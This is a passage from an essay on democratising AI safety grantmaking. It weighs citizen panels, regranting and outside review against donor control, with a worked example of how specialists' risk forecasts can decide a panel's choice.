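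An AI safety funder could at least find out how a citizen panel's choices differ from those of its staff. It could give both groups the same 200 applications, keep each from seeing the other's decisions, and publish both lists. Evaluators could later check which of the funded projects met their stated goals, without knowing which group had chosen them.

### Calls for shared control

Cremer and Kemp wanted democratic control to begin earlier, with the study of existential risk. In a 2021 paper, they argued that a small and unrepresentative group had built the field around its own ideas of a good future, including longtermism and faith in advanced technology. Those ideas affected which dangers the group studied and which remedies it considered. They wanted researchers to bring in people with different values.

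On releasing the paper, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had feared that they or their institutions would lose funding because of it. Cremer called on effective altruists to break up large funding bodies, fund critical work and allow bottom-up control over how the money was spent.

More people took up such demands after FTX collapsed. In January 2023, an anonymous group of effective altruists proposed moving towards collective funding decisions, starting with small experimental budgets. Some decisions would involve both experts and a random sample of effective altruists. This would have made the movement's leaders more answerable to its members, but it would have given the wider public little say, because the members are self-selected and, like Moskovitz and Tuna, unelected.

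Defenders of the existing system replied that the money belonged to its donors, who might stop giving if they lost control of it. They also worried about losing expertise. A specialist who has spent years on alignment may see that a plausible proposal repeats a failed idea, and a newcomer could miss this even after a good lecture. Saunders-Hastings partly answered this concern in her reply to Reich in Boston Review, where she described the assumption that rich people will spend money better than others as the most troubling thing about foundations' influence. But AI safety donors mostly rely on specialists' judgement instead of their own. A panel could hire the same specialists as advisers, as long as it could also hear from people who disagreed with them.

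Another worry is that the most active people would take over. If 10,000 people could vote on a grant and only 500 did, an organised group of 251 would win. Random selection makes this much harder, because campaigners can't choose to be on the panel. But a forceful member can still dominate the discussion, as some members of the Guter Rat complained.

The objection that applies most directly to AI is that a global risk has no obvious electorate. A panel of 50 drawn in proportion to the world's population would have about nine members from India and only two from the United States, though American companies build many of the most advanced AI systems. Such panels are feasible, as a Global Assembly on climate change showed in 2021 when it brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world. But no government had to follow its advice, and nobody had elected its members. Such a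 panel could still represent people outside the United States better than a single American couple does.

### Values from citizens, forecasts from specialists

Panels may be more useful for deciding what matters than for predicting what will happen. Several organisations have used public deliberation for questions about AI, though not to distribute safety grants. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, which overlapped by roughly half with the company's own. Meta held discussions about chatbots with more than 1,500 people in four countries that year. In 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 randomly chosen residents for recommendations on AI in Europe.

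A safety funder could ask such a forum how long a delay in new medicines people would accept for a given reduction in catastrophic risk, or how to weigh wrongful decisions by welfare algorithms against deaths in a possible disaster. Specialists would estimate how likely the disaster was and how much a project would reduce the risk.

But whoever provides the forecasts may still decide the outcome. Suppose a panel judges that preventing 10,000 wrongful refusals of welfare is worth as much as preventing one death. One project would prevent 200,000 refusals, so the panel values it as much as preventing 20 deaths. Another project costs the same and would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people.

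| Specialists' estimate of the reduction in risk | Deaths prevented, on average | Better project by the panel's values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 5 | welfare algorithms |
| 1 in 250 million | 20 | equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | catastrophic risk |

The panel's values are the same in every row, and only the forecast changes. If the donor picks the specialists who make the forecasts, the donor can still largely determine which project wins, even without meaning to. A fairer process would let panel members choose some of the specialists and would show them the whole range of estimates. Panel members could also say how they want to act when specialists disagree by a factor of a hundred, since how cautious to be is partly a question of values.

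### Which remedy answers which objection

| Remedy | Who chooses the grants | What it helps with | What the donor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing reasons | funder's staff | taxpayers can see what they helped pay for | every decision |
| Outside review | funder's staff | mistakes and conflicts of interest | the right to ignore the findings |
| Regranting | people the donor appoints | one team's blind spots | the choice of who decides |
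| Advisory citizen panel | funder's staff | harms that staff rank too low | the right to reject the advice |
| Binding citizen panel | citizens | unequal control over grants | the choice of sum and subject |

Regranting doesn't answer any of the democratic objections to large donors, even if it improves the grants. Publishing the reasons for grants and the sources of funding does more for taxpayers, and it would also help legislators see who paid for the advice they receive. Independent review most directly addresses a funder's personal or financial ties to AI companies.

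People worried about present harms would gain most from a panel, because its members could challenge the decision to put catastrophic risk first. An advisory panel might be enough if the funder had to publish a reply to each recommendation. Otherwise the funder could accept the advice it already agreed with and ignore the rest without explanation.

Only a binding panel removes the donor's control over grant decisions, and even that only partly answers the political-equality objection. A lottery gives everyone in the pool a similar chance of being chosen, but the public can't vote out the 50 people it selects. A panel can also fund advocacy, as the Guter Rat did, so private money could still support campaigns that some citizens oppose. If the members all came from one country, people abroad might lose a donor who had been paying attention to them.

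Every remedy in the table also depends on the donor's consent. Engelhorn could have kept her €25 million, and nobody could have made her hold a second council. Voluntary panels therefore preserve the freedom to give that Berger defends, but the public gets a say only if the donor is willing to share power. Saunders-Hastings proposes avoiding this by having juries or lotteries distribute tax revenue. She accepts that donors might then give less, in which case the public would have to decide how to make up for the lost diversity and innovation.
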